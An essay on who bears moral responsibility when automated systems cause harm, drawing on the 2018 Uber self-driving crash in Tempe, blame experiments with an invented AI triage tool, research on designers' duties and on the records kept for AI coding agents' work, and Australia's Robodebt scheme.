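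Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the test route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Her lawyers said in court that she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played (Fox News, *Uber driver behind wheel fatal self driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

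The investigators also found several failings at Uber:

- The company switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others.
- Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.
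- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did look, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings.
- The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. It also called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

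Prosecutors distinguished between the driver and the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in another part of Arizona. In a letter dated 4 March, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", gave no reasons, and returned the case for further review. She advised the police to have an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its report on the company's failings eight months later.

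Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

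Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had working brakes, a clear view and training that covered jaywalking pedestrians, and she broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. A nurse who sees only a coloured label for a few seconds has no comparable chance to prevent a death. Complacency may explain why an operator's mind wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for playing a television show. It was therefore fair to blame Vasquez for not watching the road.

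The criminal case ended with her, which looks unfair. Uber knew from its own recordings that operators used their phones, and it still removed the second person and the backup brakes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored both and added a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds, so these precautions were evidently possible. Omitting them, whether or not it was a crime, was at least as serious as many lapses for which people blame individuals.

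The public had blamed the driver much earlier. Elish recounts that news coverage turned to Vasquez once a video of her glancing down appeared. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The NTSB's preliminary report, which described the software failures and the disabled brakes, came out two months after the crash. People could watch what the driver did on video, but they had no similar view of Uber's decision to use one operator instead of two.

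### Blame for a misclassified patient

Researchers can use invented cases to test how much blame people would assign if they heard about everyone involved from the start, which news coverage cannot show. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two online experiments with a case very close to the one used here. An AI triage system called Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it, and the board that commissioned it.

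In the first experiment, each of 260 participants read about a nurse who had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could only intervene (on the loop) or was out of the loop. Ratings of Astra were effectively the same in all three versions. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were almost the same whether she was in or on the loop, but both versions differed sharply from the one in which she was out of it. The gap was more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse, which is very large, and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board.

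These participants did not put much weight on the distinction between approving a decision (in the loop) and being able to stop it (on the loop), though lawmakers and scholars do. They may be right, because a nurse who confirms a wrong rating and a nurse who watches it take effect have both missed a chance to prevent the harm. If a hospital moved the nurse from in the loop to on the loop, the public would probably blame her just as much, even though she would then have to notice errors without being prompted.

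The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three arrangements and also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the system did not meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. Responsibility ratings for the nurse and Astra did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that bad design leads people to place more blame higher up the chain of decisions but does not make them care less about who was closest to the event.

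The paper calls the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but it is modest by usual standards. Setting aside the effect of the loop, the two conditions accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Who could intervene mattered much more to participants than whether the system was trustworthy.

A hospital can meet or fail the tracing condition whatever the nurse herself can see, so the experiment does not show that people blame a nurse just as much when she has no means of doing her job. To find out whether people excuse the nurse with the label, researchers would have to vary her time and information directly. The hospital's own staff designed Astra, so the case also cannot show how people divide blame between a hospital and an outside supplier.

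### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Earlier experiments on cars separated the operator's mistake from the machine's. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors and can override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one scenario, both make a mistake: the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on having caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

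| Main driver | Monitor | Rating of main driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In the third row, as in the Tempe crash, a machine drove and a human monitored it. The machine's rating was about 10 points lower than when another machine monitored it. When the machine was the monitor, its rating was 15 points lower with a human partner than with another machine. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain these differences.

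Awad and colleagues describe blame as shifting from the machine towards the human. Their results suggest something slightly different, because the humans' ratings barely depended on the partner. A human monitor scored 72.7 beside a machine and 74.0 beside another human. The machine was blamed less, but the human was not blamed more. This fits Elish's claim that the technology escapes blame better than it fits her image of an operator who absorbs it.

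People blame a human for missing a chance to correct the machine, not just for being there. In another scenario, a human main driver stays on a safe course and the machine wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. The machine's blame score was 83.9 and the human's was 19.3. In a second study, with 779 participants, a person sitting in a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve scored 32.6, compared with 70.2 for a human who was supposed to monitor the machine.

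When a hospital requires a nurse to confirm every rating an AI tool gives, it creates chances to find human error. If the tool worked alone, a wrong rating would be the tool's mistake, and nobody would look for a mistake by the nurse. Once she has to confirm the rating, she has also made a mistake, even if she had no way of recognising the error. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of such risks, warn that reducing people to clicking buttons makes them complacent and less aware of what is happening. The hospital's requirement may therefore also make the nurse more likely to confirm a wrong rating.

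The two sets of experiments conflict on whether human oversight lowers the machine's rating. In the second car study, the car's rating fell from 75.6 when it drove alone to 59.5 when a human monitored it. Astra's rating stayed the same whether or not the nurse could intervene. The setting might explain the difference, since people may think of a car as a driver but a triage tool as equipment. Whom participants could rate may also matter, since those in the triage experiments could hold the IT staff and the board responsible separately, whereas those in the first car study could rate only the two drivers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also suggests that blame for a machine and blame for the people behind it can change independently.

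Even the car results have limits. In a third study by Awad and colleagues, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and people no longer blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers guessed that their main result might extend to doctors, judges and other professionals, but they also mentioned a case in which attention focused on a risk-assessment algorithm rather than the judge, after a man the judge had released before trial was linked to a killing in San Francisco. Professionals with high standing may be able to shift blame onto a machine more easily than a nurse or a test driver can.

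### Whether rules should follow public judgement

All these experiments measure whom people blame, which does not settle whom they should blame. Even if nine people in ten blamed the nurse with the coloured label, she would have had no way to spot the error. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) makes a related point about control rooms, where an operator who rightly trusted a reliable alarm system may be unfairly blamed when it fails.

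There is nevertheless a case for letting public judgement limit how rules assign responsibility. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that if rules assign responsibility in ways people find strange or opaque, people may see them as arbitrary or unfair and be less willing to accept and follow them. If the hospital told the patient's relatives that the nurse bore no responsibility and that a committee that chose a cut-off score bore all of it, they might well suspect a cover-up, and other patients might stop trusting the hospital's investigations.

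Public judgement can also be morally sound. Participants distinguished strongly between a nurse who could intervene and one who could not, and philosophers who think blame requires control would agree. A rule that ignored this difference would be both worse and less popular.

The opposing case is that people's intuitions let the most powerful parties off too easily. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will excuse carmakers whenever the human driver also made a mistake, which would give the companies little reason to improve their designs. They cite the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside a crashing car because everyone blamed the driver. Regulation then established that a car should protect its occupants in a crash, which forced manufacturers to improve their designs. If courts and regulators had followed public opinion,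 more people would have died.

Blame can also discourage operators from correcting a machine's mistakes. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers might learn not to intervene if that makes the machine more likely to be blamed. A nurse could likewise confirm a rating she doubts because she alone would be blamed for a mistaken override.

The argument from legitimacy is weaker than it first appears, because the triage experiments measured how people assign responsibility, not whether they would reject or disobey a rule that assigned it differently. The results also suggest that the public would not object to holding a board responsible for a badly designed system, since participants already did so to some extent. People would probably object to excusing the nurse. An investigator could show the relatives the screen she saw and how long she had to look at it. This might not persuade them, but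 it would give them the facts they need to judge fairly.

The history of car safety suggests that regulators need not wait for public opinion to change. A manufacturer has a duty to build a car that protects its occupants, whether or not the driver is careful. Regulators could likewise require a hospital to justify the time and information it gives its nurses, even when a nurse has plainly been careless. In the Tempe case, the same principle would have required Uber to answer for disabling the car's automatic emergency braking and for having only one operator on board, regardless of what Vasquez was doing on her phone.

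## What designers and deploying organisations answer for

Before Rafaela Vasquez set out on the evening of the Tempe crash, Uber's managers and engineers had decided to put only one operator in each car and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Similarly, by the time a triage nurse sees a rating on her screen, other people have decided what the tool should predict, which records it should learn from, which mistakes to tolerate and how long she may look at the rating. She has minutes at best to consider questions that they had months to think about.

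### Decisions made before the nurse sees a rating

In the triage case, the company and the hospital's board divide the early decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: whether the tool copies past nurses' ratings or predicts who will need urgent treatment | Designer | A tool that copies old ratings will repeat the nurses' old mistakes |
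| Data: whose records the tool learns from | Designer | It will probably do worse on patients who seldom appear in the records |
| Error trade-off: the urgency score below which a patient counts as low priority | Designer proposes, deployer approves | A higher cut-off misses more sick patients, and a lower one makes the urgent queue longer |
| Interface: what the nurse sees beside the rating | Designer builds it, deployer configures it | A nurse who sees only a coloured label cannot recognise a wrong one |
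| Staffing: how many ratings each nurse must check | Deployer | Nurses with too many ratings will confirm some of them unread |
| Whether to use AI at all | Deployer, though the designer decides whether to offer the tool for triage | Some patients will die of wrong ratings, with the tool or without it |

The board should choose the error trade-off, even though it can look like a technical setting. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients urgently need a doctor. With one cut-off, the tool wrongly rates five of the 50 as low priority and 100 other patients as urgent. With a more cautious cut-off, it misses only two but wrongly rates 300 others as urgent, and the sick patients have to wait among them. Whether finding three more patients is worth the longer queue depends partly on how many doctors the hospital has at night, which the company does not know. The company can calculate both sets of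 figures from its tests, however, and must give them to the board. If it ships a default cut-off without explaining it, it has in effect chosen for the hospital.

Each organisation may lack information that the other has. The company knows that few patients over 80 appear in its training records, and the board knows that three nursing homes send their residents to its emergency department. Anyone who knew both facts could foresee fatal errors among the very old. The company should therefore say plainly which patients it trained and tested the tool on, and the board should compare them with the patients it treats.

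Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest defining in advance where a system may operate. The car industry already does this for automated driving by specifying the road types, weather and other conditions outside which the human driver is responsible. They add a moral boundary, because a system may be able to do things it ought not to do. For example, the triage tool can produce a rating for a two-year-old, but the hospital should not allow this if the tool was trained only on adults. People may also decide to rule out a system entirely in some settings.

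Refusing to use AI can also lead to deaths. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who prefers a slower or less discriminating human process to a more precise AI-enabled one accepts avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety". But the AI option is also "less proven", so the commander may not know that it would spare anyone. A hospital board can learn more before it decides by running the tool for a few months with the ratings hidden from the ward, then comparing them with the nurses' own. This wouldn't affect anyone's treatment. Without such a trial, the board would be guessing if it adopted the tool and also if it rejected it.

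### Unpredictability as a choice

The company might accept all these duties and still say that it could not have predicted the fatal rating. Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, denies that complex technology can by itself leave nobody responsible. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow write as if engineers follow a technical path to its inevitable end. Research on the history and sociology of technology suggests instead that funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public all influence what engineers build and what people adopt. She mentions a 2012 US Defense Department report that shifted emphasis from independent robots to robots that support human decisions.

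Johnson argues that a responsibility gap would arise only if people made two separate decisions, first to create, release and accept systems that nobody understands or controls, and second to accept that nobody answers for what those systems do. The first decision does not commit them to the second, since people already hold engineers and companies responsible for some outcomes that they could not control. Whether a gap arises therefore "depends on human choices not technological complexity". She also worries that calling a gap inevitable makes people comfortable with the idea and distracts them from designing systems that keep humans responsible.

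Johnson does not argue that whoever releases an unpredictable system is to blame for its errors. That would take a further argument, which might go like this:

1. The company knew, or should have known, that nobody could predict which patients the tool would get wrong.
2. It could have held the tool back, restricted its use or tested it for longer.
3. It released the tool anyway.
4. Therefore, it chose to expose patients to that risk and must answer for the choice.

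On this argument, unpredictability is no excuse. But the company can have to answer for a risk without being to blame for it. As with the driver with epilepsy, blame depends on whether the risk was unreasonable. The company can defend itself by showing how often the tool erred in tests, how often nurses erred without the tool, and how the company planned to find and correct errors after release.

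Johnson describes technology as the outcome of negotiations in which some people push in one direction, win others over and prevail. This is a weak point in her argument, because a choice made this way may not belong to anyone in particular, which brings back the problem of many hands. She answers that each party is accountable for its own contribution, so investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the users followed them. This works reasonably well for the triage tool, because identifiable people at the company approved its release and identifiable board members voted to buy it.

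### Misuse, borrowed models and junior engineers

The argument applies only to risks the company could have known about. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a hammer's manufacturer is not responsible when someone uses the hammer as a weapon. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, likewise think designers should not be liable when users do something wrong that nobody could foresee.

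Suppose an insurer obtains the triage ratings and refuses to pay for the ambulance whenever the rating was low. The company that supplies the triage system may fairly say that it did not foresee the first case, but it can then prevent others by changing its contracts or restricting access to the ratings. It also cannot dismiss predictable bad uses as misuse. Decades of research on automation bias make it predictable that busy nurses will confirm ratings without reading the notes, even if the manual forbids it.

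It is harder to say who should have foreseen what if the company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose language model. The supplier has never heard of the hospital, and the company did not choose the model's training data. Suppliers may try to settle responsibility by contract. GitHub's terms for its generative AI services, which Farrag and Saber collected, make customers "solely responsible" for any application or agent they create with them. Such a clause may affect who pays, subject to product liability law, but the customer still lacks the supplier's knowledge of the model.

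Asking each party about its own contribution, as Johnson does, divides responsibility more fairly. The supplier should answer for what it disclosed about the model's weaknesses and for any change it made without warning. The company should answer for testing the adapted tool on emergency patients. Even if the supplier disclosed too little for the company to judge the tool's safety, the company should still answer for choosing to build on that model. A supplier that publishes its model for anyone to download can foresee less about each use, but it also cannot recall the model later, so it has more reason to look for dangerous weaknesses before release.

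Some designers have very little say within the company. A junior engineer who prepares the training records, for example, cannot postpone the launch. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority. By that standard, she is not responsible for the decision to launch, but she is still responsible for doing her work carefully and reporting what she finds. If she tells her manager that patients over 80 are missing from the records and he launches the tool anyway, he is responsible for that decision.

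In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) considers it generally reasonable to assign responsibility to people with computing expertise, because they are best placed to notice and correct problems. Goetze allows for exceptions, such as when a senior leader insists on deploying an unreliable system despite warnings from technical staff. Such cases may not be exceptional in large companies, where executives make the decisions with advice from engineers.

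### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think that somebody should take responsibility even if the executives and the board members also did their jobs well and the patient died of an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) responds to Sparrow's argument about weapons that choose their own targets. It proposes that before anyone deploys such a weapon, a person of high military or political standing should publicly agree to answer for whatever it does, in return for the prestige of an office. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. The person need not have caused a particular killing, because the agreement itself connects them to it, much as people connect the word "chair" with chairs by agreeing to use it that way. Champagne and Tonkens argue only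 that someone can be responsible for the results if a country uses these weapons, and they do not endorse the weapons themselves.

Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating but say that informed consent makes it fair. Consent can change what a person owes. If the hospital's medical director agreed to answer for the tool's errors, the relatives can demand an explanation from her, and she has little ground for complaint if she has to resign. But her consent does not change whether she did anything wrong. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his brother's crime. Similarly, if the director approved the tool on good evidence, relatives who think she was careless are mistaken, whatever she signed. The proposal can therefore ensure that someone is accountable, but that person deserves the blame only if they were also at fault. This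 is a serious limitation, because Champagne and Tonkens, like Sparrow, want someone whom others can justly punish.

A hospital could also abuse the idea by writing employment contracts that make every nurse accept responsibility for the tool's errors. A nurse who would lose her job by refusing has not consented freely, and she has no power over the tool. Requiring that the person who accepts responsibility have high standing avoids this, but then the idea works only if powerful people agree to do it.

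A few have agreed to something similar. Lima and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which Volvo's chief executive promised to accept all liability when the company's cars are driving themselves. However, a company can promise money more easily than its executives can promise to accept blame. Lima and colleagues doubt that designers will take on as much responsibility as they should. They call it *agency laundering* when people distance themselves from a morally suspect decision by letting an algorithm make it. The hospital could require a named director to sign before anyone switches the tool on. That director will probably want to see the test results, and if nobody is willing to sign, the board has reason to doubt the tool.

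Goetze's proposal applies whether or not anyone is willing to sign. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not pour it. In Goetze's terms, the parents are *morally entangled* with what the child did, because they have shaped how the child behaves and nobody can exactly separate their influence from the child's own agency.

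Designers have a similar connection to a system that learns. They choose its training data and its reward function (the score it learns to maximise), and they decide when training is complete. When the system does harm, they should therefore do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, compensating the victims, explaining what happened and repairing the system. Goetze also applies this to people who deploy systems. The same connection entitles them to some credit when a system does good.

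This avoids the problem of undeserved blame. The company's engineers could apologise to the relatives without confessing to carelessness, and then look for other patients whom the tool would misrate in the same way. But Goetze's measure of how much each person owes is less convincing. Entanglement is stronger the more important the connection is to someone's identity. A founder who has devoted her life to the tool would then owe the relatives more than an executive who sees it as one product among many, even if both had the same power over its release. A fairer measure would be how much each of them shaped the tool and could have changed it.

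Enforcement is also a problem. Goetze notes as a weakness of professional codes that a computing association can expel a member but cannot stop that person from working in the field, whereas a finding of malpractice can stop a doctor from practising. But a duty based on moral entanglement is no easier to enforce, because an employer, a contract or a court would still have to make the company apologise, pay or repair the tool.

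### When explanations move the blame

Designers owe an explanation, among other things, but Lima and colleagues argue that explanations from the system itself can draw attention away from designers. Their argument is about *post-hoc* explanations, which a system gives after a decision while its inner workings remain opaque. For example, the triage tool might display "low priority: normal pulse, no fever".

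People may shift some of the blame to an AI system that explains its decisions. People judge one another partly by their reasons, so a system that gives reasons can look like someone who acted on them. An explanation can also make the system seem more capable, and people tend to blame those who seem able to prevent a harm.

Blame may also shift to the affected person. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have led to a different decision, such as "urgent if the patient had reported chest pain". Relatives could take this to mean that the patient should have spoken up. Such explanations suggest control that people often lack. Lima and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that he has too little collateral, which does not help him if he cannot get more.

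They say much less about operators, noting only that responsibility may shift from designers to users because users are close to the harmful decision. This could happen in the hospital. Once every rating comes with a reason, the board can say that the nurse had all the information she needed, even if the reason left out what mattered.

Lima and colleagues cite earlier studies rather than running their own experiment. In some of these studies, people blamed AI systems for harm, and in one they blamed a system that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. Other studies found that people trust explanations too much, and that even people with a background in AI misuse them. These findings support separate steps of the argument, but they do not show that adding an explanation moves blame away from designers. Researchers could test this by telling two groups about the same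 fatal rating and showing only one group the tool's explanation.

Lima and colleagues also report arguments in favour of explanations. Robbins argues that explanations help maintain meaningful human control, so that people can trace responsibility back to humans. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result next time. If a hospital removed the explanations, it might also be harder to discover that the tool was rating patients by how many symptoms they had, which would protect the company more than the nurse.

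The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests, since Lima and colleagues agree that using such systems responsibly requires explanations. They prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly, and want designers to test explanations on both users and affected people. They also suggest that a system might have to state that it is not an agent, and they want the law to set out each party's duties. The hospital could add the names of the people missing from its explanation, such as the director who approved the cut-off.

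### What a record of responsibility contains

To hold designers and deployers to these duties, an investigator needs evidence of who decided what. Software teams already keep detailed records of their work, and Farrag and Saber examined what these records show when AI agents write the code. An agent typically proposes a change in a *pull request*, which someone then reviews, approves and merges into the program.

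The study, first published in August 2026 and revised in September, covers 121 archived items, including the documentation of four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages about the code-hosting platform's controls, and 18 policy documents from seven companies. Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For each step they asked who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences under the company's terms, and what record remains.

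The tools' documentation has an answer for all but nine of the 92 combinations of tool, step and question that applied. This count excludes the consequences, which only the terms assign. The terms are much less specific. They generally make the customer responsible for the output as a whole, and none of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine steps in the sense programmers use.

Farrag and Saber also classified 18 ways of checking an agent's work. Fifteen of them hold up the work until the check happens. A person does the check in 12 of these, and software does it in the other three. But the vendors say customers can switch on, switch off or get permission to bypass 13 of the 15. None of the documentation describes a record showing that customers did the checking the terms require.

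Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, while its documentation describes a feature that evaluates low-risk changes and approves them itself. GitHub's audit log keeps review events for 180 days and does not show whether a submitted review approved the change or only commented on it. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the documented records who had endorsed the change and why.

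GitHub also deliberately separates duties. Its coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who gave the agent the task cannot approve the result either. But on 1 September GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve changes, an option that is off by default.

The study covers what companies document, not what programmers do, and offers no evidence that the missing records have harmed anyone. A second coder, working independently on 12 of the 18 kinds of check, agreed with 23 of 25 classifications. Claims that something was missing from the documentation were less reliable, since later readers refuted five of the eight they tested. Farrag and Saber also cite a study of actual projects by Peralta and colleagues, who examined 717 pull requests from AI agents by hand. Of the requests that people accepted, 5.5% showed no visible trace of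 interaction, and 33.1% of those they rejected showed no reason for the decision. Someone may still have read a change without leaving a trace.

A hospital could keep a more useful record than "confirmed". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log human decisions about design, use and policy, so that an investigator can trace a harmful outcome to the decisions behind it. They also want the people making these decisions to know at the time that they are responsible for them. For the cut-off, the record could name the medical director who approved it and include the error figures she saw, the ward manager's objection about night shifts, and a date for reviewing the decision. After the death, an investigator could see that the director had known the tool would miss five urgent patients in 50, and could ask her why she thought that acceptable.

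Some people object that compulsory records of checking show compliance rather than judgement, a view that Farrag and Saber mention but do not try to refute. The objection is a good one if a nurse has to write a justification for each of 60 ratings an hour, because she would soon be copying the same sentence. It is weaker for the board, which makes a handful of decisions about the tool over several months and presumably already keeps minutes.

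## What people subject to a decision owe and are owed

A record that names the director who approved the cut-off is of little use to the patient's relatives unless somebody has to show it to them. Neither they nor the patient chose the triage tool, yet the chain of responsibility that Methnani and colleagues describe includes people whom a technology merely influences. Including them could mean that others owe them an account. It could also mean that they have limited duties of their own, such as telling the truth and reporting errors they notice, or that they share responsibility for the decision with the company and the board.

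| Affected person | Claim to an account | Limited duties | Co-author of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in the triage queue | Yes, and the relatives inherit it after a death | To describe symptoms truthfully, if well enough to do so | No, having chosen neither the tool nor the cut-off |
| Benefits claimant | Yes, including the figures the agency used | To report income truthfully and correct mistakes she notices | Only if she deceives the agency and so brings about a wrong decision |
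| Pedestrian struck by an automated car | Yes, or the family | To take the care that any pedestrian owes to traffic | No |

The first column needs an argument because a hospital could accept that it must keep its tool safe but deny that it owes anyone its reasons.

### Answering to someone

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh traces the two familiar conditions of responsibility, control and knowledge, to Aristotle. Aristotle lists the instrument a person uses among the things she may be ignorant of. A judge who lengthens a sentence on the advice of software she cannot explain does not fully know what she is doing. People who act on an AI system's output therefore need explanations for their own sake.

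Coeckelbergh thinks this is only half of the case for explanations. People are also responsible to those affected by their actions, whom he calls "patients", and must be able to answer when those people reasonably ask why. Since he assumes that only humans can really give reasons, the people who develop and use AI owe this answer, and the system has to be transparent enough to let them give it.

Suppose the nurse and the director understand the tool perfectly but refuse to speak to the relatives. On Coeckelbergh's view, they have failed the relatives, even though they know everything they need to act responsibly. Nor can the hospital meet its duty by printing out "low priority: normal pulse, no fever", because on this view a person must answer the relatives and can use the system's output only to help do so.

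The answer need not cover everything that led to the rating. When people explain things to each other, they select what the listener wants to know, so Coeckelbergh suggests asking affected people what kind of explanation they need. The relatives may care more about whether anybody read the notes than about how the tool weighs a pulse.

Being affected by a decision cannot be enough to entitle someone to a full explanation, though. When a hospital rates one patient as urgent, others wait longer. A man with a sprained ankle is therefore affected by a stranger's heart attack, but the hospital should not tell him the stranger's medical details. He can fairly ask how the queue works and why his own rating was low. Coeckelbergh requires the question to be rightful and reasonable, which allows for this limit but leaves others to decide where it lies.

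He also leaves open which of the many people involved must answer. The company and the hospital could each send the relatives to the other. It seems fairest for the hospital to answer first, because the patient came to it for help, and to get whatever it needs for the answer from the company. Even then, the relatives may get only reasons, since Coeckelbergh's addressee, unlike Bovens's forum, need not have the power to impose consequences.

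### What affected people can be asked to do

Affected people often know things that nobody else does. Only the patient can feel the chest pain, and a claimant knows best which weeks she worked. They have a duty to be truthful, because without truthful answers neither the tool nor the nurse could do much for them.

It would also be condescending to deny that people subject to a decision have any responsibility. A man who invents chest pain to jump the queue may delay someone sicker, and he is to blame for that even though he is subject to the tool's decisions. Coeckelbergh raises a similar point about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after Twitter users had interacted with it. Other scholars mainly held its designers, its developers and those who released it responsible, but Coeckelbergh finds it unclear why the Twitter users should be much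 less responsible. Anyone who set out to corrupt the chatbot did so knowingly and by choice.

Most people affected by an AI decision have neither a choice about being involved nor the information to contest it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that pedestrians who encounter automated vehicles did not choose to be involved in their use. They also describe a hiring system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. The applicants see neither the score nor an explanation of it, so they can hardly represent themselves. A patient who arrives by ambulance is in much the same position, and depends on the hospital too much to argue.

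The pedestrian is the hardest of the three cases, because investigators of the Tempe crash counted Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as a contributing factor, and Coeckelbergh lists the pedestrian among those who might be responsible. Herzberg had an ordinary duty to watch for traffic. But that duty was no greater than it would have been with a human driver, and she could not have known that the software was losing track of her. Carmakers that asked pedestrians to carry beacons for their cars to detect would be giving part of the designers' job to people who never agreed to do it.

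These cases suggest that no one has a duty they lack the means to carry out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set much the same limit for those who control a system, and here it applies to the people affected. Suppose the hospital asks waiting patients to report any worsening of their symptoms. A patient can do this only if she knows which changes matter and can reach someone. If she is alone in a corridor with no bell, her silence is the hospital's failure. If she does not speak the nurse's language, the hospital has to find an interpreter before it can blame her for leaving something out.

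The principle needs two qualifications. First, it should not excuse people who deliberately get rid of the means to meet a duty. A claimant who shreds her payslips to hide her earnings cannot prove her income, but she should not benefit from that. Second, the principle applies to duties to do something, and to blame for not doing it, rather than to debts. An honest claimant who was overpaid A$2,000 and spent it may be unable to repay it, but she still owes the money, though a decent agency would give her time.

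Being able to find flaws in an AI tool does not give the people it affects a duty to report them. A patient who happens to be a statistician might be able to work out that a hospital's tool does badly with people her age. The hospital could not blame her for failing to report this, though it could thank her if she did.

Consent does not easily make affected people co-authors of a decision. A patient who signs a form accepting computer-assisted triage, when the alternative is to leave the emergency department, has not helped to decide anything. The earlier patients whose records trained the tool have not either, although Coeckelbergh counts people who give their data, knowingly or not, as part of the causal history. A patients' representative who sees the error figures and votes on the cut-off is a co-author. She should answer to the other patients for her vote, which does not make them co-authors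 too.

### Robodebt

The Australian government broke this principle on a large scale between about July 2015 and November 2019. Its Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid social security. It averaged each person's income from tax records over the fortnights of a period, then compared the average with the income that person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her earnings averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the scheme would suggest that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. This calculation involves no machine learning and a clerk could do it by hand, but automation allowed the government to do it for hundreds of thousands of people.

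The woman then had to explain the discrepancy. If she did not provide enough information, the Department of Human Services decided she owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or her bank account. According to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to account for income from several years earlier.

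In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. He approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. He wrote that the government should have made sure the debts had a legal basis before demanding payment, because of the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the two sides.

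Justice Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made thousands of documents public. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) includes long extracts from its report. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging income might conflict with the law, which required officials to consider income fortnight by fortnight. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later stated that no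 new legislation was needed. It also stated, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change.

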